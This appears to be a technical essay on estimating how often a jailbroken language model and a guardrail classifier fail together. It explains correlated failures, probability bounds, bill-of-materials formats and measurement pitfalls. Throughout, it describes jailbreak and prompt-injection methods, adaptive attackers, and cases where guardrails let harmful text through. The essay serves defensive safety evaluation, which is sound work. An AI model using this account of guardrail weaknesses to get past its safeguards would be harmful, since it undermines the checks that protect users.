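# Combining a model's jailbreak rate with a guardrail classifier's miss rate when their failures are not independent

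## The two attested rates and the temptation to multiply them

Most companies that offer an application built on a large language model license the model from one supplier, take a safety filter from another, and connect the two behind their own interface. An *integrator* is a company that assembles supplied components in this way and is responsible for the result.

The language model, or *generator*, writes the answers. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests, but people can sometimes get around the refusal with attack prompts (jailbreaks), for example by disguising the request as fiction or putting it in code. The generator's *jailbreak rate* is the share of attack prompts in a stated test set that get a harmful answer.

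The filter is a *guardrail classifier*, a separate model that detects harmful text. An input classifier checks the user's request before the generator receives it, and an output classifier checks the generator's answer before the user does. The classifier's *miss rate* is the share of harmful items in a stated test set that it lets through.

The integrator receives each rate in an *attestation*, a signed statement by a supplier or an outside assessor that a component had a certain property under stated test conditions. Neither rate is the *joint failure rate*, the share of attack prompts on which the generator and the classifier both fail, which is when a harmful answer reaches a user. The company needs the joint failure rate to decide whether to launch, whether to pay for a second classifier that will also block some harmless requests, and what to promise its customers. Suppose it has resolved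 not to launch if more than 1% of attack prompts would get through. An 8% jailbreak rate and a 5% miss rate are both over that limit, but the joint failure rate may still be below it.

### A table with one number missing

Take a test set of 500 attack prompts. The generator's supplier ran the model on all of them with no classifier in front and got 40 harmful answers, a jailbreak rate of 8%. The supplier of an input classifier ran it on the same 500 and it let 25 through, a miss rate of 5%. (Real suppliers may well have used different prompts. That is the first thing to check, and the next section deals with it.)

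Every prompt belongs in exactly one of the four inner cells below, where *x* is the number of prompts on which both components failed.

| | Classifier misses | Classifier blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator answers harmfully | *x* | 40 − *x* | 40 |
| Generator gives no harmful answer | 25 − *x* | 435 + *x* | 460 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The attestations supply the totals in the margins but not *x*, and the joint failure rate is *x* divided by 500. The totals put bounds on that rate, which a later section works out, but the bounds are wide. If *x* is 2, the joint failure rate is 0.4% and the company can launch, but if *x* is 10, the rate is 2%, twice the limit.

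The suppliers of the generator and the classifier need not be hiding anything, since neither had the other's component. To find *x*, someone has to match the two sets of results prompt by prompt or test the two components together.

### What the paperwork can hold

Suppliers might provide the missing number with the components. They increasingly describe models in an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable inventory of a model, its data and its test results. The two most important formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, and the standards body Ecma International has ratified it as ECMA-424. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project.

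CycloneDX has the more detailed entry for a metric. The code documentation for version 1.6, *Class ModelCard_QuantitativeAnalysis_PerformanceMetrics*, lists its four fields as the type of metric, its value, the slice of the test data it covers, and a confidence interval. The examples for version 1.7 in OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, use the same four. The generator's supplier could enter "jailbreak rate" as the type, 0.08 as the value, the name of the attack set as the slice, and about 5.9% to 10.7% as the confidence interval (the 95% interval for 40 failures in 500, by Wilson's method).

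These intervals are worth checking before use. The guide's example entry gives Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba, a score of 58.2 on a general-knowledge benchmark, far outside its stated confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. The note underneath gives the interval as 95% ± 0.72, so someone seems to have mistaken the confidence level for the score.

A classifier's miss rate should also be reported with the threshold at which it was measured. Most guardrail classifiers produce a score, and the application blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the classifier block less and miss more, so a 5% miss rate applies at only one threshold. The CycloneDX metric has no field for the threshold, but SPDX records it in *metricDecisionThreshold*, where each threshold should match a metric in the same AI package.

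SPDX is looser in other respects. In version 3.0.1, its *metric* field is a dictionary entry, a label with a value beside it. A worked example from SPDX consists of the label "f1" and the number 0.4669192. The field's description mentions uncertainty and the characteristics of the tested population, but a supplier who wants to record either has to invent a label for it. The field is still a dictionary entry in the draft of version 3.1, whose first release candidate SPDX put out for review in January 2026.

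Neither format has a field for the failures of two components on the same items. An integrator who had measured *x* could still record it, because Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* allows name-value properties for data it does not officially support, and its declarations section lets a party set out claims, evidence and attestations and sign the document. But software that reads the file would have no standard way to recognise the figure as a joint failure rate or to identify the two components it concerns.

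The Qwen-7B example in OWASP's guide shows how this goes in practice. It lists jailbreaking as a known weakness, in free text, and recommends Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the same Qwen family, as an input and output filter. The entry gives no rate for the pair. (Whether a classifier from the generator's own family is a good choice of partner is a question for later.)

OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 JSON Reference* was still the latest reference in mid-November 2026, but in *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* OWASP promises a release in the autumn and expects Ecma's approval in December. In version 2.0, each claim will include the technique and tool behind it, the degree of confidence, the location of the evidence, when the claim was made and who made it. That would make an attested rate of 8% easier to check. The announcement doesn't mention a measure of joint failure, though, so for now the integrator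 should expect the two marginal rates without the rate at which the model and the guardrail fail together.

### The exact rule and the shortcut

There is a rule for combining the two failures that holds in every case:

P(both fail) = P(generator fails) × P(classifier misses, given that the generator failed)

The second factor is a *conditional probability*, computed only over the 40 prompts on which the generator gave a harmful answer. If the classifier missed *x* of those 40, the *conditional miss rate* is *x*/40. Multiplying it by 40/500 gives *x*/500, the share of all prompts on which both failed.

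The integrator doesn't have *x*/40. It has 25/500, the classifier's miss rate over the whole test set, and the temptation is to use that instead. This is the *product rule*:

8% × 5% = 0.4%, or 2 prompts in 500

The substitution is correct if the two failures are *independent*, meaning that knowing one has happened does not change the chance of the other. In the table, the failures are independent if the classifier misses the same share of prompts in both rows. This happens only when *x* = 2, where the classifier misses 2 of the 40 prompts that defeated the generator (5%) and 23 of the other 460 (also 5%).

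If *x* = 10, the classifier misses 10 of the 40 (25%) and 15 of the 460 (about 3.3%). It still misses 25 of 500 overall, so its supplier can truthfully attest to a 5% miss rate. But on the 40 prompts where the integrator needs the classifier, its miss rate is five times the attested rate.

This can happen because the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two rows, and the weights are lopsided:

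5% = 0.08 × (miss rate where the generator failed) + 0.92 × (miss rate where it did not)

So 92% of the weight in the classifier's attested rate comes from prompts on which its verdict made no difference, because the generator would not have answered them harmfully. As the generator improves, it answers fewer prompts harmfully, and we can learn less about the classifier's misses on those prompts from its attested miss rate.

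It is easy to confuse independence with separateness. The two suppliers may never have met, and their products may share no code and exchange no signals while running. None of that makes the failures independent in the sense the product rule requires. What counts is whether the prompts that defeat one component are also more likely than average to defeat the other, and there are good reasons to expect this, which a later section takes up. (Dependence can also run the other way, with each component catching what the other lets through. Then *x* is below 2 and the product rule is too pessimistic.)

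The confidence intervals don't account for the gap either. The 95% interval for the classifier's miss rate, based on 25 misses, is about 3.4% to 7.3%. Multiplying the upper ends of the two intervals, 10.7% and 7.3%, gives roughly 0.8%, which is still under the company's 1% limit and well below the 2% that corresponds to *x* = 10. The intervals reflect the sampling error in each rate, measured on 500 prompts, but not the overlap between the two sets of failures.

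### The shortcut in print

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length preprint from October by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), uses the product rule to quantify the value of stacked safeguards. It starts with the fair complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." It then gives each layer a probability of missing an attack and multiplies those probabilities together.

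For a direct prompt injection, an attack in which the user writes instructions meant to override the system's own, they suppose that the model refuses 60% of attempts, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The misses are then 40%, 30% and 50%:

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06

So 6% of attacks get through all three. In the book's code, a loop multiplies the miss rates, and a comment labels that step as the independence assumption. The book also reports a simulation of 2,000 requests per class of attack that agrees with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. The simulation checks the arithmetic but does not test the assumption, because the book declares its illustrative detection rates in advance and presents the results as holding under independence.

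Darapaneni and colleagues name three ways in which the independence assumption fails. First, layers built from the same model family fail on the same inputs. Second, layers that can't process the same language fail together. If an input classifier can't parse transliterated Telugu, the output classifier probably can't either, so multiplying miss rates measured in English doesn't give the true residual rate for an Indian deployment. Third, in a design with two language models, where one reads untrusted documents so that the other never has to, an attack that crosses the channel between them reduces the design to a single layer.

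They still call the arithmetic the right starting point because it identifies the attacks that only one control can stop. It does this reasonably well. When the malicious instruction is in a retrieved document, the input classifier never receives it, and adding the classifier lowers the book's residual only from 80% to 76%. A layer that misses nearly everything can't reduce the residual much, whether or not its failures are independent of the other layers' failures.

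The product becomes a problem when it is treated as an estimate of the remaining risk, and the book comes close to doing this in its deployment advice. One condition for release is that the residual rates in an attack test suite stay below declared limits, and for those limits the book refers the reader to the figure computed with the product rule. The suite is a safeguard because Darapaneni and colleagues intend it to measure the correlations that the formula leaves out. If the layers tend to fail together, the measured rate should exceed the calculated one and delay the release. An integrator with two attestations and no such suite has no measured rate to check the calculation against. It would compare 0.4% with its 1% limit and launch, whether *x* was 2 or 10.

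## Checking that the two rates describe the same requests and the same kind of failure

The four-cell table only makes sense if both components received the same 500 prompts and "failure" meant the same thing throughout. Otherwise the 40 and the 25 come from different experiments, there is no *x* for them to share, and no formula can get a joint failure rate out of them. The integrator can find most mismatches by reading the two attestations closely and asking the suppliers a few questions, before running anything. (Passing the checks doesn't make the failures independent. It only means that *x* exists and someone could count it.)

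### The prompts and the attacker

The first check is whether both rates were measured on the same kind of prompts, because classifiers miss far more of some attacks than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guardrail models and reports error rates of 8.9% to 27.8% on standard prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Attacks phrased as corporate security testing got through 96.8% of the time. One explanation is that developers have tuned their models to the public benchmarks. So if one supplier measured the classifier's 5% on JailbreakBench and the other measured the generator's 8% on business-framed attacks, the classifier might stop hardly any of the 40 harmful answers.

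Two attestations that name the same attack may still describe different requests. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guardrail configurations against nine attacks. Some are fixed lists of prompts. Others, such as TAP, use a language model to rewrite each prompt until it works, so two guardrails in front of the same generator receive different prompts. Two attestations could both cite TAP on JailbreakBench and have no prompt in common, so the integrator should ask for the prompt files.

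Anyone combining the two rates should also read some of the test prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten prompts about political activities from a published test set. Complying with any of them was supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy, but only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. If the generator answers a harmless prompt and the classifier lets it through, the table may record a joint failure even though both components did the right thing.

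The two rates may also come from different attackers, or from attackers that kept trying for different lengths of time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran two automated attackers against a model behind the same guard classifier in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. A genetic search that recombined stock sentences succeeded on 3% of attempts. A language model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded on 19%, with about a thirtieth of the genetic search's budget. An integrator with 8% from one attacker and 5% from another therefore can't correct for the difference in attackers by assuming that the longer search was the harsher test.

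### What counts as one failure

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an "attack success rate" is usually the share of harmful goals the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

Suppose the 500 prompts are ten versions each of 50 harmful requests, and 40 of the prompts get harmful answers. The rate per prompt is 8%. But the supplier might count a request as broken if any of its ten versions works. The 40 answers could come from as few as 4 requests or as many as 40, so the attested rate could be anything from 8% to 80%. Measuring the share of attackers who succeed within an afternoon would give another figure. The classifier's 5% is a share of prompts, so only a generator rate per prompt belongs in the same table.

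The effect can be very large. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues took apart, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had the best of 392 answers to each request, and the older one had a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. (The next section returns to repeated attempts.)

Another language model, the grader, usually decides which answers are harmful. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 answers and the same instructions to eight graders. The share they marked as complying with the attack ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Several of the smaller graders labelled harmful instructions as "evasive" when they were presented as a story or a historical account. On a second set of 900 answers, one of these graders found no compliance, yet it agreed with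 the reference grader on 78% of the items because most of the answers were plain refusals. A high agreement figure in an attestation is therefore weak evidence that the grader can recognize harmful answers.

The jailbreak rate also depends on how a jailbreak is defined. Under the reference grader, 52.0% of the first 900 answers were not refusals but only 16.9% complied, and a supplier could call either number a jailbreak rate.

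Grader errors also distort a low rate more than one might expect. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic:

recorded rate = (share of harmful answers flagged) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − true rate)

If the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, a recorded jailbreak rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.5%, and roughly 24 of the 40 answers graded harmful are harmless. Any of those 24 that the classifier let through would be counted in *x*, although nothing harmful reached the user.

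Graders also sometimes decline to grade an answer. The grader Alotaibi and Ahmed used declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and scoring those as harmless would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of their safeguards.

The suppliers may also define harm differently. *CourtGuard* (2026) contrasts the strict success criterion of HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, with moderation policies that treat an answer as unsafe if it helps someone act, even if it includes disclaimers or is framed as hypothetical. If the generator's supplier used the first standard and the classifier's supplier used the second, the 40 leaves out some answers that the classifier's supplier would call harmful. The integrator can best fix this by choosing the definition that matches its own policy and having one grader apply it to all the stored answers.

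### Verdicts that ask for a human

Some classifiers can return a third verdict besides "allow" and "block", and whoever computes the miss rate has to decide how to count it. This came up in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested gates that approve or stop each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. Four of the gates were language models acting as judges. Of the 560 test actions that a gate should block, one judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, allowed 8 and sent another 47 to human review.

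This judge missed 8 of the 560 actions (1.4%) if a review counts as a catch, and 55 (9.8%) if it counts as a miss. The other three judges sent between 2 and 17 of the actions to review, so the choice of rule mattered much less for them. Yang reports every result under both rules. Switching between them reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that sent the most actions to review.

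Whether a review counts as a catch or a miss depends on the application. If the application holds the request until a person has looked at it, a review is a catch, assuming the person is there and decides correctly. If it logs the request and answers anyway, a review is a miss. Suppose the classifier in the running example let through 25 of the 500 prompts and marked another 30 for review. Its supplier could honestly report a miss rate of 5%, but in an application with no reviewers the rate would be 55 in 500, or 11%.

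Qwen3Guard, the classifier recommended in OWASP's example entry, has a similar middle category called "controversial". Its strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives each mode an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On one Chinese prompt benchmark, the smallest model scores 84.3 in strict mode and 73.0 in loose mode, but on another it scores 64.8 in strict and 73.4 in loose. The report's average uses the better mode for each benchmark, so an integrator, who has to pick one mode, won't get that average.

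### Thresholds and versions

Moving a classifier's threshold can change its miss rate a great deal. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests guard models on robot instructions whose harm is implied, not stated, with each guard's threshold set using 71 harmless robot instructions. When the threshold allowed one or two false alarms among the 71, the guards missed between 50% and 90% of the harmful runs, depending on the guard. When it allowed seven, they missed between 13% and 62%. If a supplier attests to a low miss rate at one threshold and a low false refusal rate at another, the integrator cannot rely on both figures, because it can deploy the classifier at only one threshold.

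The integrator should ask for the numerical threshold, because the threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate depends on the harmless text used to set it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

The same guardrail threshold can produce different error rates after the language model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes and their thresholds, then replaced the underlying language model. In the worst of 18 cases, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one case it fell, and the guardrail became more permissive than its owner had set it to be. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless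 ones almost exactly as well as before, so a supplier who checked only the ranking would have missed these changes.

A classifier that reads text instead of activations doesn't have this problem. But if it checks answers, a new version of the generator will give it different answers to check.

With a hosted model, the integrator may not know that the version has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but was served Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered each call. The version can matter a lot. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, counting reviews as catches, though the two runs also differed somewhat in how they delivered the tasks. An attested rate should come with the exact versions tested, taken from the call log rather than the configuration file.

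### Input classifiers and output classifiers

So far the 5% has mostly been the miss rate of an input classifier tested on all 500 attack prompts. The supplier of an output classifier normally measures its miss rate on a set of harmful answers instead. This different denominator changes how the integrator can use the rate.

In the best case, the supplier tested the output classifier on the 40 harmful answers that this generator gave to these 500 prompts, and it missed 2. Then 5% is already the conditional miss rate, the second factor in the exact rule:

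40/500 × 2/40 = 2/500 = 0.4%

This is the same multiplication as the product rule, but it is exact without assuming independence. The remaining problem is sample size. With 2 misses in 40, the 95% interval for the conditional miss rate runs from about 1.4% to 16.5%. Even with the jailbreak rate fixed at 8%, the upper end gives a joint failure rate of 1.3%, above the company's limit. Testing the classifier on more harmful answers from the same generator under the same attacks would narrow the interval.

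Probably more often, the supplier tested the classifier on harmful answers from other models, say 500 of them, and it missed 25. The miss rate is still 5%, but it no longer limits the joint failure rate for this generator, because the 25 misses are other models' answers. An input classifier that missed 25 of the same 500 prompts would limit the joint rate to 5%, since both components have to fail and only those 25 prompts get past the classifier. Here, if the generator tends to give its harmful answers in code or inside a story, the classifier might miss 30 of the 40, for a joint failure rate of 6%, or even all 40. The only guaranteed limit is the generator's own 8%.

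Many guard models can check both prompts and responses, and they have a separate miss rate for each. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, reports separate miss rates for prompts, the model's written reasoning and its final answers.

The integrator also needs to know which answers the classifier will check in the finished application. In the setup tested in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter scores each request, blocks those with high scores, and checks the generator's answer only if the request scored in the middle range. Answers to low-scoring requests go to the user unchecked. If any of the 40 harmful answers are responses to low-scoring requests, the output check will miss them regardless of its attested miss rate.

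### The same guardrail under two metrics

The survey by Wang and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. They report two figures for each guardrail. The *pass guardrail rate* is the share of attacks that the guardrail fails to stop. The *attack success rate* is the share that get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer, so it is a joint failure rate. These are some of their results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as the generator:

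| Guardrail | Attack prompts | Pass guardrail rate | Attack success rate | Success with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, reading requests | Jailbreaks collected online | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Prompt Guard, reading requests | Harmful requests in Bengali | 100.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| WildGuard, reading requests | Jailbreaks collected online | 3.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| WildGuard, reading requests | Harmful requests in Bengali | 79.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
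| WildGuard, reading answers | Jailbreaks collected online | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.8% |

Prompt Guard is either perfect or useless here, depending on the attack, so its average pass rate of 59.7% over all nine attacks doesn't describe its performance on any of them well.

WildGuard blocked about a fifth of the 315 Bengali prompts, but the attack success rate stayed at 4.4%. Apparently it blocked only prompts that the generator would have refused anyway. Under the product rule, the rate would have fallen to 3.5%.

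The 2.0% in the last row is already the joint failure rate. When a guardrail reads answers, Wang and colleagues count a miss only if the answer was harmful, but they divide by all the attack prompts. Multiplying the 2.0% by 7.8%, as if it were an ordinary miss rate, would give 0.16%, less than a tenth of the true figure. The correct rate to multiply by 7.8% is the conditional miss rate, which is about 2.0/7.8, or 26%. If the 5% in the running example were calculated as Wang and colleagues calculate theirs, 25 harmful answers in 500 attacks would have reached the user, and the joint failure rate would be 5%, not 0.4%.

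### Three quantities called joint failure

Everything up to this point has assumed a fixed list of prompts. Attackers adapt, however, and once they do, "both safeguards fail" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability*: the attacker goes after each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and we ask which harmful behaviours (a phishing email, say) are reachable past both.
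- *Prompt-level co-failure*: both safeguards receive the same prompt, and we ask whether both fail on it. This is the *x* in the table, and the exact rule is about this quantity.
- *Assembled-stack residual*: the attacker goes after the connected system, and we ask how often a harmful answer comes out. This is what the company will face after launch.

Behaviour-level overlap and prompt-level co-failure can differ. Suppose two suppliers test the same 100 harmful behaviours. One supplier's attacker gets the generator to produce 8 of them. The other supplier's attacker, using different prompts, gets requests for 5 of them past the classifier, and those 5 are among the 8. The behaviour-level overlap is 5%. But the classifier may flag the elaborate role-play that jailbreaks the generator, and the generator may refuse the bland paraphrase that gets past the classifier. If so, no single prompt defeats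 both, and prompt-level co-failure is zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the reverse is also possible, with little overlap in behaviours but a lot of co-failure on shared prompts.

Neither figure settles what happens to the assembled system. An attacker facing both safeguards needs one prompt that satisfies both at once, which may be much harder to find than a prompt for either alone. On the other hand, nobody wrote the fixed list with this pair in mind, and a determined attacker may find prompts that aren't on it. Some safeguards also change what the others receive, for example by adding text to the generator's instructions. (In the experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, which a later section describes, estimates built from separate attacks were mostly too optimistic.)

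Alotaibi and Ahmed admit to this mix-up in an earlier version of their paper, which measured behaviour-level overlap but described defences that "fail on the same inputs". If two suppliers each hired a red team to attack their own component, their rates are of this kind, and no *x* exists for them. If both suppliers ran one fixed list, *x* exists, but it describes that list and not an attacker who can adapt to the pair.

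### Whether to combine the rates

- Combine them as they stand if both suppliers used the same prompts, the same unit and the same definition of harm, and tested the versions and settings that the application will use. With an input classifier, this means going on to the bound in the next section. With an output classifier tested on this generator's harmful answers to those prompts, multiply.
- Convert them first if the mismatch is in the counting and the suppliers kept their prompt-level records. They can recount broken behaviours as harmful answers per prompt, have one grader go through all the stored answers, apply the deployed threshold to stored scores, or count review verdicts the way the application will treat them. If the two test sets only partly overlap, they can recompute both rates on the prompts in common. An output classifier's rate that already has all attack prompts as its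 denominator is the joint failure rate, so don't multiply it by anything.
- Do not combine them if the test sets have no prompts in common, if each attacker adapted to one component alone, if the output classifier's test answers came from other generators, or if a component has changed and nobody has rerun the test. The generator's 8% is still a limit for the attacks and the version it was measured on, since adding a filter that only blocks can't create harmful answers. For anything lower, someone has to run the two components on the same attacks.

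## The bound that follows from the two rates alone

When both rates describe the same prompts, the four-cell table limits *x* without any assumption about dependence, because no cell can contain a negative number of prompts:

- 40 − *x* can't be negative, so *x* is at most 40.
- 25 − *x* can't be negative, so *x* is at most 25.
- 435 + *x* can't be negative, so *x* is at least −435.
- *x* itself can't be negative.

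So *x* is between 0 and 25, and the joint failure rate is between 0% and 5%. The product rule's 0.4% is near the bottom of that range.

The 435 is 500 − 40 − 25. Dividing everything by 500 and writing p1 and p2 for the two rates gives the general rule:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ min(p1, p2)

These are the *Fréchet inequalities*. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) give their history in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. George Boole knew the rule in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no narrower range can be derived from the two rates alone. The upper end is the *dependence-free bound*, because it holds however the two failures are related.

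### What puts a pair at either end

The joint failure rate is 5% if all 25 prompts the classifier missed are among the 40 that jailbroke the generator. The classifier then misses 25 of the 40 (62.5%) and none of the other 460. The joint rate is 0% if the classifier catches all 40, in which case its 25 misses are all prompts the generator handled safely.

For real pairs, the joint rate can be at or near either end of the possible range. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WildGuard classifying requests, the rates Wang and colleagues measured on Bengali prompts allow a joint rate between 0% and 4.4%, and the actual joint rate was 4.4%. On jailbreaks collected online, the range is 0% to 3.3%, and the actual joint rate was 0.4%, fairly close to the product of the two rates, about 0.26%.

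The lower end of the range is above zero only if the two rates add up to more than 100%. This happened with Prompt Guard, which let every Bengali prompt through. The lower end is then 100% + 4.4% − 100% = 4.4%, the same as the upper end, so the joint rate must be exactly 4.4%.

### Where a given correlation falls

People who have measured dependence often report it as a correlation. Record a 1 for each prompt on which a component failed and a 0 for each prompt on which it didn't. The *failure correlation*, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. It is the amount by which the joint rate exceeds the product, divided by the standard deviations of the two columns, which are √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Rearranging gives an exact identity:

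joint failure rate = p1p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

With rates of 8% and 5%, the square root is about 0.059. A φ of 0.3 then gives 0.4% + 0.3 × 5.9%, or about 2.2%. Some other values:

| Prompts defeating both (*x*) | φ | Joint failure rate | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2% | 25% |
| 25 | 0.78 | 5% | 62.5% |

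The company's 1% limit corresponds to a φ of only about 0.10, which most people would call a weak correlation.

The table stops at 0.78 because φ can't go any higher with these two rates. Its maximum is the value at which the joint rate equals the smaller of the two:

largest φ = (min(p1, p2) − p1p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)) = 0.046 / 0.059 ≈ 0.78

Ferson and colleagues warn that not every φ between −1 and 1 can be used in the identity. In the running example, a φ of 1 would give a joint rate of 6.3%, which is higher than the classifier's overall miss rate, and a φ of −1 would give a negative rate.

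φ can reach 1 only if the two rates are equal, so, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, values for different pairs aren't directly comparable. Their own results include a good example. When they attacked each safeguard separately, the attacks succeeded 3% of the time through the guard classifier and 72% of the time through a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. The correlation between the two safeguards, taken over harmful behaviours, was 0.110. That looks like near-independence, but the largest φ that rates of 3% and 72% allow is also about 0.11. Nearly everything that got past the guard also got past the filter. An integrator who is offered a φ should therefore ask for the two rates behind it, or simply for *x*.

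### More layers, harmless requests and repeated attempts

With more than two layers, the joint failure rate is at most the smallest of the layers' individual failure rates. In the three-layer example from Darapaneni and colleagues, where the product was 6%, the bound without assuming independence is 30%, the input classifier's miss rate. In the running example, adding a second input classifier that missed 7% of the prompts would leave the bound at 5%, while adding one that missed 2% would lower it to 2%.

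For false refusals the rule is different, because a harmless request fails if *either* component stops it. If r1 and r2 are the two false refusal rates on the same harmless requests, then

max(r1, r2) ≤ combined false refusal rate ≤ min(1, r1 + r2)

Suppose the generator refuses 6% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 4%. Together they stop between 6% and 10%, where the upper limit comes from *Boole's inequality*, also known as the union bound. Independence would give about 9.8%, close to the worst case. Overlap between these errors reduces the total share of harmless requests stopped, whereas overlap between failures on attacks lets more attacks through.

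The same addition applies to layers that guard against different dangers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such layers for AI agents. One checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks that the agent is in a situation it is certified for, and the third supervises its actions as it carries them out. The agent is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If each holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, however the failures are related. An integrator needs to know whether its layers guard against the same danger or different ones. A classifier that looks only for leaked personal data won't catch the weapons instructions that another classifier misses. The chance that at least one of the two misses something can be as high as the sum of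 their miss rates.

If each attempt succeeds at most 5% of the time, an attacker who makes *n* attempts succeeds at least once with probability at most *n* × 5%. For four attempts, the bound is 20%, compared with 18.5% if the attempts were independent. From 20 attempts on, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the attacker's probability of success.

A supplier that recorded several attempts per request can improve on this limit. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses the chance that at least one of *k* recorded attempts, drawn at random, succeeded. With 2 successes in 20 recorded attempts, the estimate for five attempts is about 45%, compared with a limit of 5 × 10% = 50%.

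Both calculations are less reliable when an attacker learns from each failure, since the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. *Cortex* treats such an attack as one trial with a fixed budget. The integrator can do the same by asking for the share of whole attack sessions that succeeded instead of multiplying a per-prompt rate.

### Adding the sampling error

So far the bound applies only to the 500 prompts in the test. The company presumably cares about the wider population of attacks those prompts came from, where the classifier's miss rate could be higher than 5%.

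The *exact binomial* or *Clopper–Pearson* method gives an upper limit. For the classifier, it finds the miss rate *p* at which a test of 500 prompts would produce 25 or fewer misses only 5% of the time:

Σ (from k = 0 to 25) C(500, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 500. Solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit, and replacing 0.05 with 0.025 gives a 97.5% limit:

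| | Attested rate | 95% upper limit | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 40 of 500 | 8% | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Input classifier, 25 of 500 | 5% | 6.9% | 7.3% |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. Often none of the sampled answers is harmful, and the equation then has a simple solution. For zero harmful answers in 500, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%.

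The textbook interval based on the normal approximation would have a width of zero in that case, as if the test had proved that the component never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They generally prefer Wilson's method or a Bayesian one to the exact method, which tends to give wider intervals than necessary. For a limit that a company is going to promise to its customers, though, erring on the wide side seems right. The exact method is available in SciPy, a free Python library. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the 97.5% limit in the table, not the 95% one.)

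The company could launch on the bound alone if the classifier missed at most one of the 500 prompts. With one miss, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.9%, and with two it is about 1.3%.

The method also assumes that the prompts are independent draws. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals can be much too narrow when they ignore clusters of related test items. Suppose the 500 prompts are 100 requests in five versions each, and the classifier always misses either all five versions of a request or none. Its 25 misses are then equivalent to 5 misses in 100, which raises the 95% upper limit from 6.9% to 10.2%.

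### Taking the smaller of two limits

The bound is the smaller of the two true rates. It could be estimated by computing a 95% limit for each component and keeping the smaller one, but whether this is valid depends on how the suppliers chose their prompts.

Suppose each supplier drew its own 500 prompts at random from one large pool. This is an exception to the rule against combining rates from different prompts. Although there is no shared table, the pool has a joint failure rate, and both attested rates are estimates for that pool. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the integrator keeps the smaller limit, an unlucky draw by either supplier can make that limit too low, and the chance of this error can approach 10%.

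*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a trial that counts as a success if the drug appears to work on either of two independent measures. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the trial as a whole has a chance of nearly 5%.

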